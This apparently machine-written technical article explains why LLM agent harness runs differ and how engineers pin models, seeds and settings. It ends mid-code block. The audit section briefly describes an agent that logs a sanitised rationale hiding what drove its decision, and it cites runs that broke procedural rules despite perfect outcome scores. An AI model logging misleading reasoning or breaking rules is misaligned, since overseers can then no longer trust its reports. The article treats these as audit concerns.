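# Building deterministic LLM agent harnesses, and when variation between runs is worth keeping

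## What an agent harness does and where its runs can differ

A large language model takes in text and continues it. On its own it cannot open a file, run a test suite or look up a weather forecast. An agent harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it those abilities. The harness builds the prompt, calls the model, runs the tool calls in the model's output, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. Many engineers call it a scaffold. Well-known examples are Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which edit code on a programmer's own machine. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model working together.

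Two runs of the same harness on the same task will usually differ. A run's trajectory is its full ordered record (every prompt, model output, tool call and tool result). Two trajectories can diverge at a single word of phrasing and still end in the same bug fix, or one can end in a fix that works and the other in a fix that breaks the program.

### How a model picks the next token

A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and computes new scores for the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare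 the pick to rolling a die weighted by the model's probabilities.

Temperature is a number that divides each token's score before the softmax. Suppose a coding agent is about to type a shell command and the only possible next tokens are `rg` and `find`, which search, and `ls`, which lists files.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rg` | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 1 |
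| `find` | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0 |
| `ls` | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scores, which shifts probability toward the most likely token. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.95. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so serving software instead skips the random draw and takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

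When the temperature is above 0, a random number between 0 and 1 determines the choice. At temperature 1, numbers from 0 to 0.665 select `rg`, numbers from there to 0.910 select `find`, and the rest select `ls`, so 0.71 selects `find`. At temperature 0.5, the same number selects `rg` because the range for `rg` is wider.

The generator computes its sequence of draws from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Runs with the same seed can still differ if the probabilities change. For example, if the probability of `rg` rises from 0.665 to 0.72, a draw of 0.71 selects `rg` instead of another option. The runs can also differ if one makes an extra draw, because every later draw in that run then comes from a different place in the sequence.

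### The loop, and what comes into it from outside

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the Codex harness turns this token machine into an agent. The model's output is either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as "run `ls` and report the output". If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Stripped down, most harnesses look something like this:

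```
prompt = instructions + tool_list() + machine_info() + task  # BOUNDARY: tools, machine, user
for step in 1..max_steps:
    if clock() > deadline: return "out of time"              # BOUNDARY: the time
    reply = model(prompt, settings)                          # BOUNDARY: model output
    prompt = prompt + reply
    if reply has no tool calls: return reply
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = run_tool(call)                              # BOUNDARY: tool result
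        prompt = prompt + result
return "out of steps"
```

A boundary is a point where the harness receives something it does not determine. The rest of those ten lines is ordinary code, which does the same thing every time if it receives the same inputs at the boundaries.

The first line has three boundaries: the working directory, the user's shell, and the tool list. Codex writes the directory and shell into the prompt, so starting the same task from another folder changes the prompt. The tool list can include tools from outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools into agents, and those servers can change their lists mid-conversation.

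A model may never stop requesting tools, so harnesses impose limits. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* lists the usual ones: a maximum number of turns, a token or dollar budget, a wall-clock timeout, and an explicit check that the goal is met. People tend to forget that the timeout can make runs differ. A step limit works the same way every time, but a slow network can make one run time out at step 40 while an otherwise identical run finishes.

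Long runs add a boundary that the pseudocode leaves out. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness requests a shorter list of items from OpenAI's server to replace the history. Part of that list is encrypted so that the harness can't read it, and every later step depends on the list.

### Six sources of difference

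Random drawing is the only source of variation that engineers add on purpose. Two independent draws from the temperature-1 column above give the same command about 51% of the time, and a run contains thousands of draws. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one coding model repeatedly at temperature 1 and found that the typical pair of runs first differed at the fifth token.

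Rounding can make runs differ even when no token is drawn at random. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can change with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 requests to a Qwen model for an account of Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0, produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

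The company that serves a model can also change the model or the software that runs it without changing the model's name. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates and replaced kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) among the reasons commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs. To guard against such changes, the study compared any two methods using runs from the same day. The provider can also control part of the prompt. In the Codex setup, OpenAI's server supplies the content of the system message, so an edit there would reach every run without any change to the harness.

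Tools can return different results in different runs because the data they read changes. Bolin's sample configuration includes a weather-forecast tool, and an agent that calls it on Monday and again on Friday will get different forecasts even if the model is pinned. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, also counts smaller changes, such as those in the header lines that content-delivery networks attach to web responses. Tools also fail at different moments because of rate limits or slow replies.

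Variation that comes from the harness's own code is the easiest to fix. When Codex first supported MCP tools, a bug caused it to list them in an inconsistent order. Bolin reports this as a problem of wasted computation, because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only when the new prompt begins exactly like the old one. But reordering the tools also changes the prompt, which changes the model's output probabilities. Earlier studies that Bjarnason and colleagues cite found that changes with no effect on meaning, such as spacing or the order of examples, can substantially shift a model's performance.

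The last component is the grader, the code or model that decides whether a run succeeded. It runs outside the loop, so it can change the score but not the trajectory. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge whether answers matched the reference. A language model judge has all the sources of variation described above, and Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based graders. The study also counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer, so a slow server could lower an agent's accuracy.

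*AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding-agent configuration five times. Most of the variation in the overall score came from the agent completing a task in one run and failing it in another, and less came from the judge's scores.

### Why small differences grow

A stray word often does no harm in a single question-and-answer exchange, but in an agent it stays in the prompt. Bolin notes that each Codex prompt contains the whole previous prompt as an exact prefix, followed by the new output and tool results. This helps the system reuse computation, but it also means that an odd phrase at step 2 is still part of the input at step 50, along with everything that followed from it.

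Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case, in which the model Qwen3-32B had to change a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file while the second searched a whole directory, so they got different tool results. The first run inserted its new method in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second found the right place and passed.

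The same cascade can happen without any tool calls. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes it within a single answer, where a rounding difference in a reasoning model's early tokens leads to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different result.

A long run can be unlikely to repeat even when each step almost always does. Suppose each step repeats with probability 0.99, given that all the steps before it have repeated. Then a 50-step run repeats from start to finish with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. A 200-step run repeats about 13% of the time. For a 95% chance of repeating all 50 steps, each step must repeat with a probability of about 0.999.

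Even a 0.99 probability of repeating each step is hard to achieve. If a step consists of 500 tokens, each token has to repeat with a probability of about 0.99998. A run of 50 steps is not unusual, since the 60,000 trajectories that Bjarnason and colleagues collected contain 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run.

These figures are the chances of an identical run, but a run that differs has not necessarily gone wrong. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that the first question should be which differences affect what happens next, rather than whether two runs produced identical outputs. Two patches with different code can meet the same requirement and behave in the same way, in which case the difference doesn't matter downstream. A different choice of tool does matter if it modifies something outside the agent's workspace.

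### Greedy is not the same as deterministic

An agent is deterministic if the same inputs give the same run. Setting the temperature to 0 makes decoding greedy, which means only that no random draw takes place, although people often treat the two properties as the same.

On a real server, greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same model and context because rounding can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding always generates the same string in these conditions, which is correct only as mathematics. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) lists server-side variation under greedy decoding as a threat to its results. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks passed in one of two runs at temperature 0 and failed in the other.

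The reverse case, a program that draws at random and still repeats, is easy to build. Thinking Machines Lab gives a short script that sets a seed of 42, shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times and adds them up after each shuffle. Rounding produces 102 different totals. The shuffles are random for practical purposes, but anyone who reruns the script in the same software environment gets the same sequence of shuffles.

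Language models can also sample tokens reproducibly from a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampling routine for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The routine computes noise from the seed, adds it to the token scores and picks the token with the highest total. With the same inputs and seed, it returns the same token every time, even at temperatures above 0, but changing the seed can change the token.

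Calling an agent deterministic is useful only if you also say which inputs are held fixed. Thinking Machines Lab observes that an inference server can be perfectly deterministic given the complete set of requests it is handling, yet look erratic to a customer who sees only one of them. Similarly, a harness that fetches a live weather forecast will vary from day to day, but replaying Monday's forecast from a log removes that source of variation.

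### Where repetition helps and where it gets in the way

Holding everything fixed is possible in some setups but takes substantial resources in most, so the question is which uses of an agent need repeatable runs, which need variation, and what resources each requires.

Debugging is the clearest reason to make runs repeatable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a developer may not be able to tell whether a test failed because of a real defect, an unlucky sample, the environment or a mixture of these. If the developer can't reproduce the failure, they have little evidence for finding the cause.

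Other uses benefit from variation between runs. If a test suite can check whether a patch is correct, ten different attempts are more useful than ten identical ones. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general, because variability is central to what these models do. That position is too broad, since deterministic inference helps when someone has to find out why an agent deleted a file.

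*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between how well an agent does on one attempt, how well it does with retries, and whether it succeeds every time. According to Anthropic, which measure to use depends on the product, since one success is enough for some tools, while customers expect a support agent to work every time.

Determinism and variation both have drawbacks. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% with its two faster deterministic configurations, and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Using variation requires a full run for every extra attempt, and those attempts help little without a reliable way to pick out the good one.

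## Deciding what has to repeat

Before pinning anything, an engineer has to decide how alike two runs must be to count as the same. Stricter matches take more work to achieve, and few purposes need the strictest. Suppose a customer-service agent handles the same refund request twice. The two runs could differ at any of these levels:

| Level | What has to match | A difference it reveals |
|---|---|---|
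| Final decision | The outcome | One run approves the refund and the other refuses it |
| Tool set | Which tools appear | Only one run checks the customer's identity |
| Ordered tool names | Names, order and repetitions | One run checks identity before paying, the other after |
| Names and arguments | Also the inputs to each call | One run refunds $50, the other $500 |
| Names, arguments and results | Also what each tool returned | The same balance lookup returns different balances |
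| Bitwise identical text | Every bit of the trajectory | One run writes "refund approved", the other "approved the refund" |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes the first five levels. Among the tool levels, runs that agree at a richer level must also agree at every coarser one, because you can compute the coarser record by discarding information from the richer one. For example, two runs with the same ordered tool names must have the same tool set, though runs can also use the same set in different orders.

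The final decision doesn't fit into this ordering. Two runs can both check the customer's identity and then look up the refund policy but differ on whether to approve the refund, or they can both approve it after different checks. Only bitwise agreement on the whole trajectory covers both the steps and the decision, since the decision is part of the text.

You also have to decide what counts as equal within a level. Tool calls that differ only in the order of their fields are usually equivalent, but a different account number is usually an important difference. Khatchadourian warns against discarding fields just to improve the score.

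### The same runs at several levels

Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, gave agents two synthetic jobs with 50 cases each. In compliance triage, the agent investigates an alert about a transaction and answers "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate". In data operations, it investigates a faulty data record and answers "auto-fix", "escalate" or "quarantine". The study covers 2,957 runs in 12 configurations, each pairing one model with one task. Models on local machines ran each case eight times, and models behind a provider's API ran each case three times.

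The study's measure is case unanimity, the share of cases on which every trial agreed. A score of 84% means that all the trials matched on 84% of the cases, which is different from 84% of individual trials matching. Four of the 12 configurations show how much the level matters:

| Configuration | Trials per case | Decision | Tool set | Ordered tool names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data operations | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
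| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, data operations | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Sonnet's decisions on data operations were fairly repeatable, but the order of its tool calls was not. GPT-OSS repeated its tool order more often than its decisions. On three compliance cases, it made the same calls in the same order in all eight trials but reached different decisions.

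In case DQ-001, a record with a negative trade price, Sonnet answered "quarantine" in all three trials but did not always take the same steps. In the first trial, it looked up the exception, consulted earlier fixes twice, queried the reference data and called the tool that escalates to a human. In the other two, it consulted earlier fixes three times and never called the escalation tool. If the bank's rules required a person to look at every negative price, those two runs would have broken them.

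These figures replace those in the January 2026 abstract of *Replayable Financial Agents*, which reported 74 configurations and a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness to the evidence. The latest version drops the correlation, along with a third task that had inconsistent totals and labels. The abstract also reported 100% determinism for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in the latest figures GPT-OSS 20B repeated its decisions on only 84% to 86% of cases.

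### How the number of trials changes the score

Case unanimity falls as you add trials, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent answers "escalate" with probability 0.9 and "dismiss" with probability 0.1, independently in each trial. The probability that all k answers are "escalate" or all are "dismiss" is 0.9^k + 0.1^k. That is 73% for three trials and 43% for eight.

Qwen's 94% over eight trials is therefore a stronger result than 94% over three would be, and the table understates the gap between Qwen and Sonnet. A comparison between agents should use the same number of trials for each. Small samples can also mislead, since by the same formula an agent that makes a different choice one time in ten will probably still produce three matching runs.

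The follow-up study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), uses the share of trials that gave the most common result. This measure doesn't collapse as trials accumulate, but it can't reach zero either. With three trials the minimum is 33%, because if all three results differ, each accounts for a third of the trials.

### Arguments and wording

In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 cases and also logged the arguments and results. On the new measure, decisions agreed about 95% of the time for both models. The sequence of tool names agreed 69% of the time for Terra and 67% for Sonnet 5, and including the arguments lowered these figures to 52% and 45%. Since the minimum is 33%, an average of 45% means Sonnet 5 made three identical sets of calls on fewer than one case in five. Including the results didn't change the figures, because the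 simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments.

It is less clear whether differences in arguments matter. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Similarity between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for arguments. Model and task combinations with highly similar tool sequences were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Similarity of arguments had no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

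That conclusion is too broad. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a lookup that ignores capitalisation, and an average over such cases doesn't show that a wrong refund amount is harmless too. In case DQ-003 of Khatchadourian's follow-up, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. But in one run it worded its search for earlier fixes slightly differently and found nothing, while the other two runs found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases. It makes more sense to decide for each tool which arguments have to match.

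Exact text is almost always the wrong thing to compare. Fewer than 5% of the final answers in Yagubyan's study matched word for word. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) shows how text can mislead even when it is only part of the comparison. Dhage built a harness that forces an agent through fixed steps, with one permitted tool per step, and counted how many of 100 runs exactly matched the most common trajectory. On a legal task, the harness seemed to make runs less consistent, with matches falling from 79% to 68% for a Qwen model and from 56% to 38% for a Gemma model.

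The tool calls and outputs were nearly identical. But the model also wrote a short plan before starting, and the comparison treated "load_document" and "Load Document" as different plans. When Dhage required plans in a fixed format, both models reached 100%. Most of that improvement came from no longer comparing the model's wording, because the new logs kept only the validated steps.

### False repeatability

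Logging faults can also make a score too high, and Khatchadourian reports several in the study's own software. When the parser couldn't find an allowed answer in a model's output, it filled in the last label on the task's list, which for data operations was "quarantine". The logs don't mark these defaults, so three unreadable answers look the same as three decisions to quarantine. DQ-001 is one of the cases in doubt because its repeated label was "quarantine".

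The logs also listed a temperature of 0 for the Claude models, but the harness never sent that setting, so the provider's default applied. Anyone who trusted the logs would think Sonnet's 26% was measured at temperature 0 and would rerun the experiment at the wrong temperature.

Missing data can look like perfect agreement too. Granite 3.3, a text-only baseline, scored 100% on tool order in compliance triage because it never called a tool, and empty lists always match. Khatchadourian tested this in a follow-up with 48 runs by two small models that had agreed perfectly. Deleting the first tool call from every log, or deleting all the calls, left the agreement perfect. A check for required tools caught only half of the damaged logs, because the tools were optional in the other half. Khatchadourian caught every deletion by comparing each log with a second list, which the code that runs the tools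 had written as each call finished.

### Which level each purpose needs

Scoring usually needs only the outcome. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. The harness should check the outcome in the environment where possible. For a flight-booking agent, that means looking for the reservation in the database instead of relying on the agent's message that "your flight has been booked".

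Agreement between outcomes doesn't make them correct, though. Khatchadourian compared two automated gates that approve or block an agent's actions at a simulated bank, using situations with a known right answer. The first gate gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time but matched the bank's rules only 54.5% of the time. The second gave its most common verdict less often, 93.1% of the time, but matched the rules 82.6% of the time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of the questions produced at most two different action sequences and a wrong majority answer. A score therefore has to count successes, as pass^k does by measuring whether all k attempts succeed.

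A regression test checks that a change to the harness hasn't broken something that used to work, and for that a few important tool calls are usually enough. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, describes three ways to compare a run with a list of expected calls:

- `EXACT` requires the same names, arguments and order, with nothing extra.
- `IN_ORDER` requires the expected calls in the right order but allows others in between.
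- `ANY_ORDER` requires only that the expected calls appear somewhere.

`EXACT` suits a fixed workflow where any deviation is an error. It would be useless on Khatchadourian's cases, because Sonnet 5 would fail more than half the time with no change to the code. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe a much looser test, which asks for the weather in Mountain View and passes if the agent called the search tool. For complex tasks, they recommend checking the outcome instead of a rigid sequence of tools.

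Debugging requires reproducing the most detail, but only from the one run that failed. In the Paginator case from the previous section, the two runs diverged over a single phrase, so a developer would need the model's exact words along with every argument and result. Live reruns seldom reproduce all of this, so the system described in *Chronicle* (2026) replays a log of the failed run instead.

An audit checks whether the agent followed the rules, which the outcome alone can't show. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. The auditor needs a log of the tool calls in order, with their arguments and results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that the log should separate what a tool returned from what the model inferred from it, so that nobody later mistakes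 an inference for a fact.

An agent that also takes the same path every time is easier to audit. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found across 15 models that agents are more consistent in the types of action they take than in the order they take them, and noted that varying order complicates compliance audits. But to find out what happened in a particular run, an auditor needs an accurate log of that run, even if the agent can repeat it exactly.

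### Auditing a run like a software build

Software distributors can already let strangers check their work by making builds reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the finished program. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that several parties can then rebuild the program independently, agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as suspect. This would expose a backdoor inserted during the build.

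A coding agent's trajectory can meet a similar standard by passing two tests. Replaying the logged edits on the agent's starting commit must produce exactly the files it committed, and rerunning the logged shell commands must produce the same output, byte for byte. The argument is that a third party can then verify that the logged actions explain the commit and that the agent, rather than a person, wrote the change.

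The claim about the commit holds up because applying edits is ordinary deterministic code, which anyone can run without access to the model. If a person had made another change by hand before committing, the replayed files wouldn't match the commit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes how manual edits outside the harness leave no trace in logs of agent runs, and replaying the edits partly fills that gap.

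The claim about authorship doesn't follow. Checking a build means running the compiler again, but both of these tests take the model's outputs from the log instead of running the model again. A person could write a patch, forge a log containing the same edits and pass both tests. Ten auditors would all approve the patch because they'd all start from the same forged log. *TrajMark* (2026) addresses authorship separately, by embedding a watermark in the agent's actions.

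Running the model again would close much of the gap. With downloadable weights, logged prompts and bitwise identical inference, an auditor could regenerate each model output and compare it with the log. This check is one of the few uses that need the level in the last row of the table.

The test on shell commands will fail a genuine run if a test suite prints how many seconds it took, yet it will pass a log full of trivial `echo` commands. Reproducible Builds leaves it to the software's authors or distributors to define which files have to match, and a harness would need a similar list of outputs that must match. Each command also has to run at the right point between edits. Some commands, such as one that emails a customer, shouldn't run a second time.

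The analogy is weakest when reviewers want to know why the agent did something. They can read a program's source code to look for a backdoor, but the nearest equivalent in a trajectory is the model's stated reasoning. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that an agent may log a sanitised rationale that differs from what drove its decision. Such a log would still replay perfectly, so replaying it wouldn't reveal the difference.

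## Pinning a model served through a provider's API

Most harnesses call a model that runs on another company's servers. The harness controls what goes into each request, but the provider controls everything after that, including which machine handles the request and how that machine does its arithmetic. Pinning a hosted model means holding every part of the request fixed. This removes the variation the harness would add, but it can't make outputs bitwise identical.

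### What a request can fix

| Setting | What fixing it gives you | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The same named model | The software that serves it |
| Prompt and tool definitions | The same text sent to the provider | Text the provider adds or removes |
| Reasoning effort | The same instruction about how much to think | How much the model thinks in each call |
| Output limit | A maximum number of tokens | Everything below the maximum |
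| Output schema | Output your code can parse | The values in it |
| Region or route | Where the provider processes the request | The machine and how busy it is |

A fixed version used to be easy to recognise by the date in its name, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the newest names often have no date. Anthropic describes `claude-opus-5` as a fixed ID, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists `gpt-6-astra` as the model's only snapshot, which is OpenAI's term for a locked version. Other undated names are later pointed at new models, as OpenAI did with `chat-latest` three times between August and November 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

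A provider can change what it serves under a fixed model name. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing their names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

The harness has the most control over the prompt and the tool definitions. You can keep both in version control, sort the tool list, and leave out timestamps and random IDs. But the model may not see exactly what you sent. If a harness switches models mid-run, Anthropic's API removes any earlier reasoning that the new model can't read, and the request still succeeds. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the response reports the removal only if the harness has turned on a beta feature.

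Anthropic is stricter about edits. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, the API rejects a request if the harness changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back later reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2. A bug like Codex's inconsistent tool order should therefore cause an error if the order changes during a run.

Reasoning effort is worth setting explicitly because the default can change between models. A request that leaves it out runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on Opus 5.5. In the OpenAI forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer complained that the default also changes between GPT-5 models. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, so Anthropic recommends retesting the levels after an upgrade.

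An output limit cuts the response off at a maximum number of tokens. On current reasoning models, the count includes reasoning tokens, so a limit that suited an older model can cut off the answer on a newer one. Microsoft, which hosts and sells OpenAI's models, warns that larger limits generally make responses less deterministic, probably because longer outputs have more tokens at which they can diverge. A low limit makes more outputs match only by cutting off the parts that would have differed.

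An output schema specifies the fields a response must contain and their types. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main interfaces, states that the output will match the schema. This guarantees that a refund amount will be in the right field, but either $50 or $500 would match the schema.

Some harnesses force the model to call a particular tool. Opus 5.5 does not accept that setting. A harness like Dhage's, which permits one tool per step, can still offer Opus 5.5 a single tool, but the model may answer in text instead of calling it.

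OpenAI lets customers choose a region for each request, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a global route along with routes for the US and the EU. These choices determine where the data goes, but they don't select a machine. The route can affect which features work. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service accepts an older computer-use tool for Opus 5.5 that Anthropic's own API rejects. OpenAI's service tier, which sets the speed and price of a request, is only a preference. The tier named in the response may differ from the one requested, so the harness should log the tier in the response.

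### Seeds, fingerprints and temperature 0

In November 2023, OpenAI tried to reduce the variation that remains after all of these settings match. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced a seed that customers could set and a system fingerprint that came back with each response. The fingerprint identified the model weights, infrastructure and configuration behind the response. OpenAI wrote that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the fingerprint and all other settings matched.

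In a less impressive demonstration of its own, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a short news item about a journey to Mars, five times with no seed at temperature 0.7 and five times with a seed of 123 at temperature 0. The first five texts were all different, and the second five still included four different texts, although their fingerprints matched.

OpenAI's demonstration can't support its conclusion that the seed made the results much more consistent, because the temperature changed too, and at temperature 0 there is no random draw for a seed to fix. All ten responses also had the same fingerprint, although OpenAI wrote that the fingerprint changes whenever the request settings change.

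Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warned that variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, one developer called the seed a "false promise" and said it was pointless if the model's probabilities differ on every run.

A seed can still help when the probabilities move slightly, because it repeats the same random draws, while a run without a seed makes new ones. If rounding moves the dividing line between two tokens by 0.0001, a repeated draw gives a different token only if it falls in that gap, which happens about once in 10,000 draws.

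Temperature 0 had similar limits. In *Non-determinism of "deterministic" LLM system settings in hosted environments*, Atil and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ten times on each of eight reasoning and knowledge tasks, using settings that should have made the outputs deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model was consistently repeatable across the tasks.

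The study also reports a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible scores. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst only if all ten did. The gap therefore measures the share of questions answered correctly in some runs but not all, and no two actual runs differed by that much. All five models are now old, so the figures can't be applied to current ones, and the study tested single answers rather than agents.

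### What the providers accept now

Like temperature, the top_k and top_p settings narrow the random draw. Top_k restricts it to the k most probable tokens, and top_p restricts it to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a given threshold. The developer who criticised the seed recommended setting top_p to 0.000001, which leaves only the most probable token.

In 2026, all three big providers removed these controls from some or all of their new models. Anthropic did so first with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Google followed with Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in September.

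| Models | Temperature and top_p | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Deprecated |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | Deprecated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | Error unless left at the default | None offered |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Not among the settings Google lists as removed |

Anthropic and Google treat top_k the same way as the other two settings. Google has also announced that future generations of Gemini will return an error if a request contains any of the three.

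OpenAI still documents a seed parameter, but most agents can't use it in practice. The Chat Completions reference describes the seed as "best effort" and marks both it and the fingerprint as deprecated, with no replacement. The developer who started the forum thread couldn't find a seed in the newer Responses API, and GPT-6.2 can call tools only through that API.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off are the closest remaining options to the 2023 setup. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, both temperature and tool calls are allowed through Chat Completions when reasoning is off. Losing reasoning is a serious drawback for an agent that has to plan.

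The companies give little explanation for removing these settings. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt and points out that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". Google suggests putting explicit rules in the system instruction "to improve determinism". OpenAI's migration guide only lists the settings to remove.

Watermarking may be part of Anthropic's reason for the removal, though Anthropic has not linked the two. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that text from Opus 4.7 and some other models carries a watermark, and that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry it if the request changes the sampling settings.

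As Anthropic says, temperature 0 did not guarantee identical runs, but it did delay divergence. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the two Paginator runs at temperature 0 matched for far longer than the typical pair at temperature 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash now always runs at its default temperature of 1. Explicit instructions can help by making one token much more probable than the others, but the model still samples at random.

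Developers have also objected to how the changes were introduced. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, one developer reported more "gotchas" than Anthropic's announcement had implied. The company behind the coding tool Cursor admitted in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* that its software was still sending a temperature to a model that no longer accepted one.

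### Settings that fail without an error

Cursor's users at least saw an error. It's worse when the request succeeds but the setting has no effect, because the harness's configuration then doesn't match how the model ran.

Sometimes the provider ignores a setting. Sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0 and the seed to 5. If an engineer copies those two settings and later changes only the model name to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the request will still work, but at temperature 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash does reject custom penalties for repeated words, and getting errors for other bad settings could make the ignored temperature harder to notice.

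A client library, the code that turns a harness's function calls into requests, can also drop a setting. Some libraries leave the temperature out of requests to any model they classify as a reasoning model, so whether it is sent depends on whether the library recognises the model's name. Older versions of LiteLLM, which gives many providers a common interface, recognised only OpenAI reasoning models whose names began with `gpt-5`. They passed the temperature on to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rejected the request. The harness's own code can also drop a setting, as Khatchadourian's did with the temperature.

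Routers can also drop settings. OpenRouter forwards requests to many providers through a single API. If a request sets a temperature for Opus 4.7, Anthropic returns an error, but OpenRouter ignores the temperature and the request succeeds. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own `reasoning.effort` setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, so anyone who used it to compare low and high effort on those models before then was comparing two identical configurations.

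A router can override a setting as well. On Claude models, OpenRouter's `verbosity` setting controls the same effort level as `reasoning.effort`, and takes precedence if a request contains both. A harness that sets `reasoning.effort` to low can therefore run at high if another configuration file still sets `verbosity` to high.

### Sending the same prompt 20 times

A simple test catches most of these failures. Send one prompt 20 times at each of two values of the setting, count the distinct outputs, and log what the harness actually sent:

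```
for temperature in [0, 1]:
    outputs = []
    for i in 1..20:
        request = build_request(test_prompt, temperature)
        reply = send(request)
        log(request.body_as_sent, reply.model, reply.service_tier,
            reply.token_counts, reply.text)
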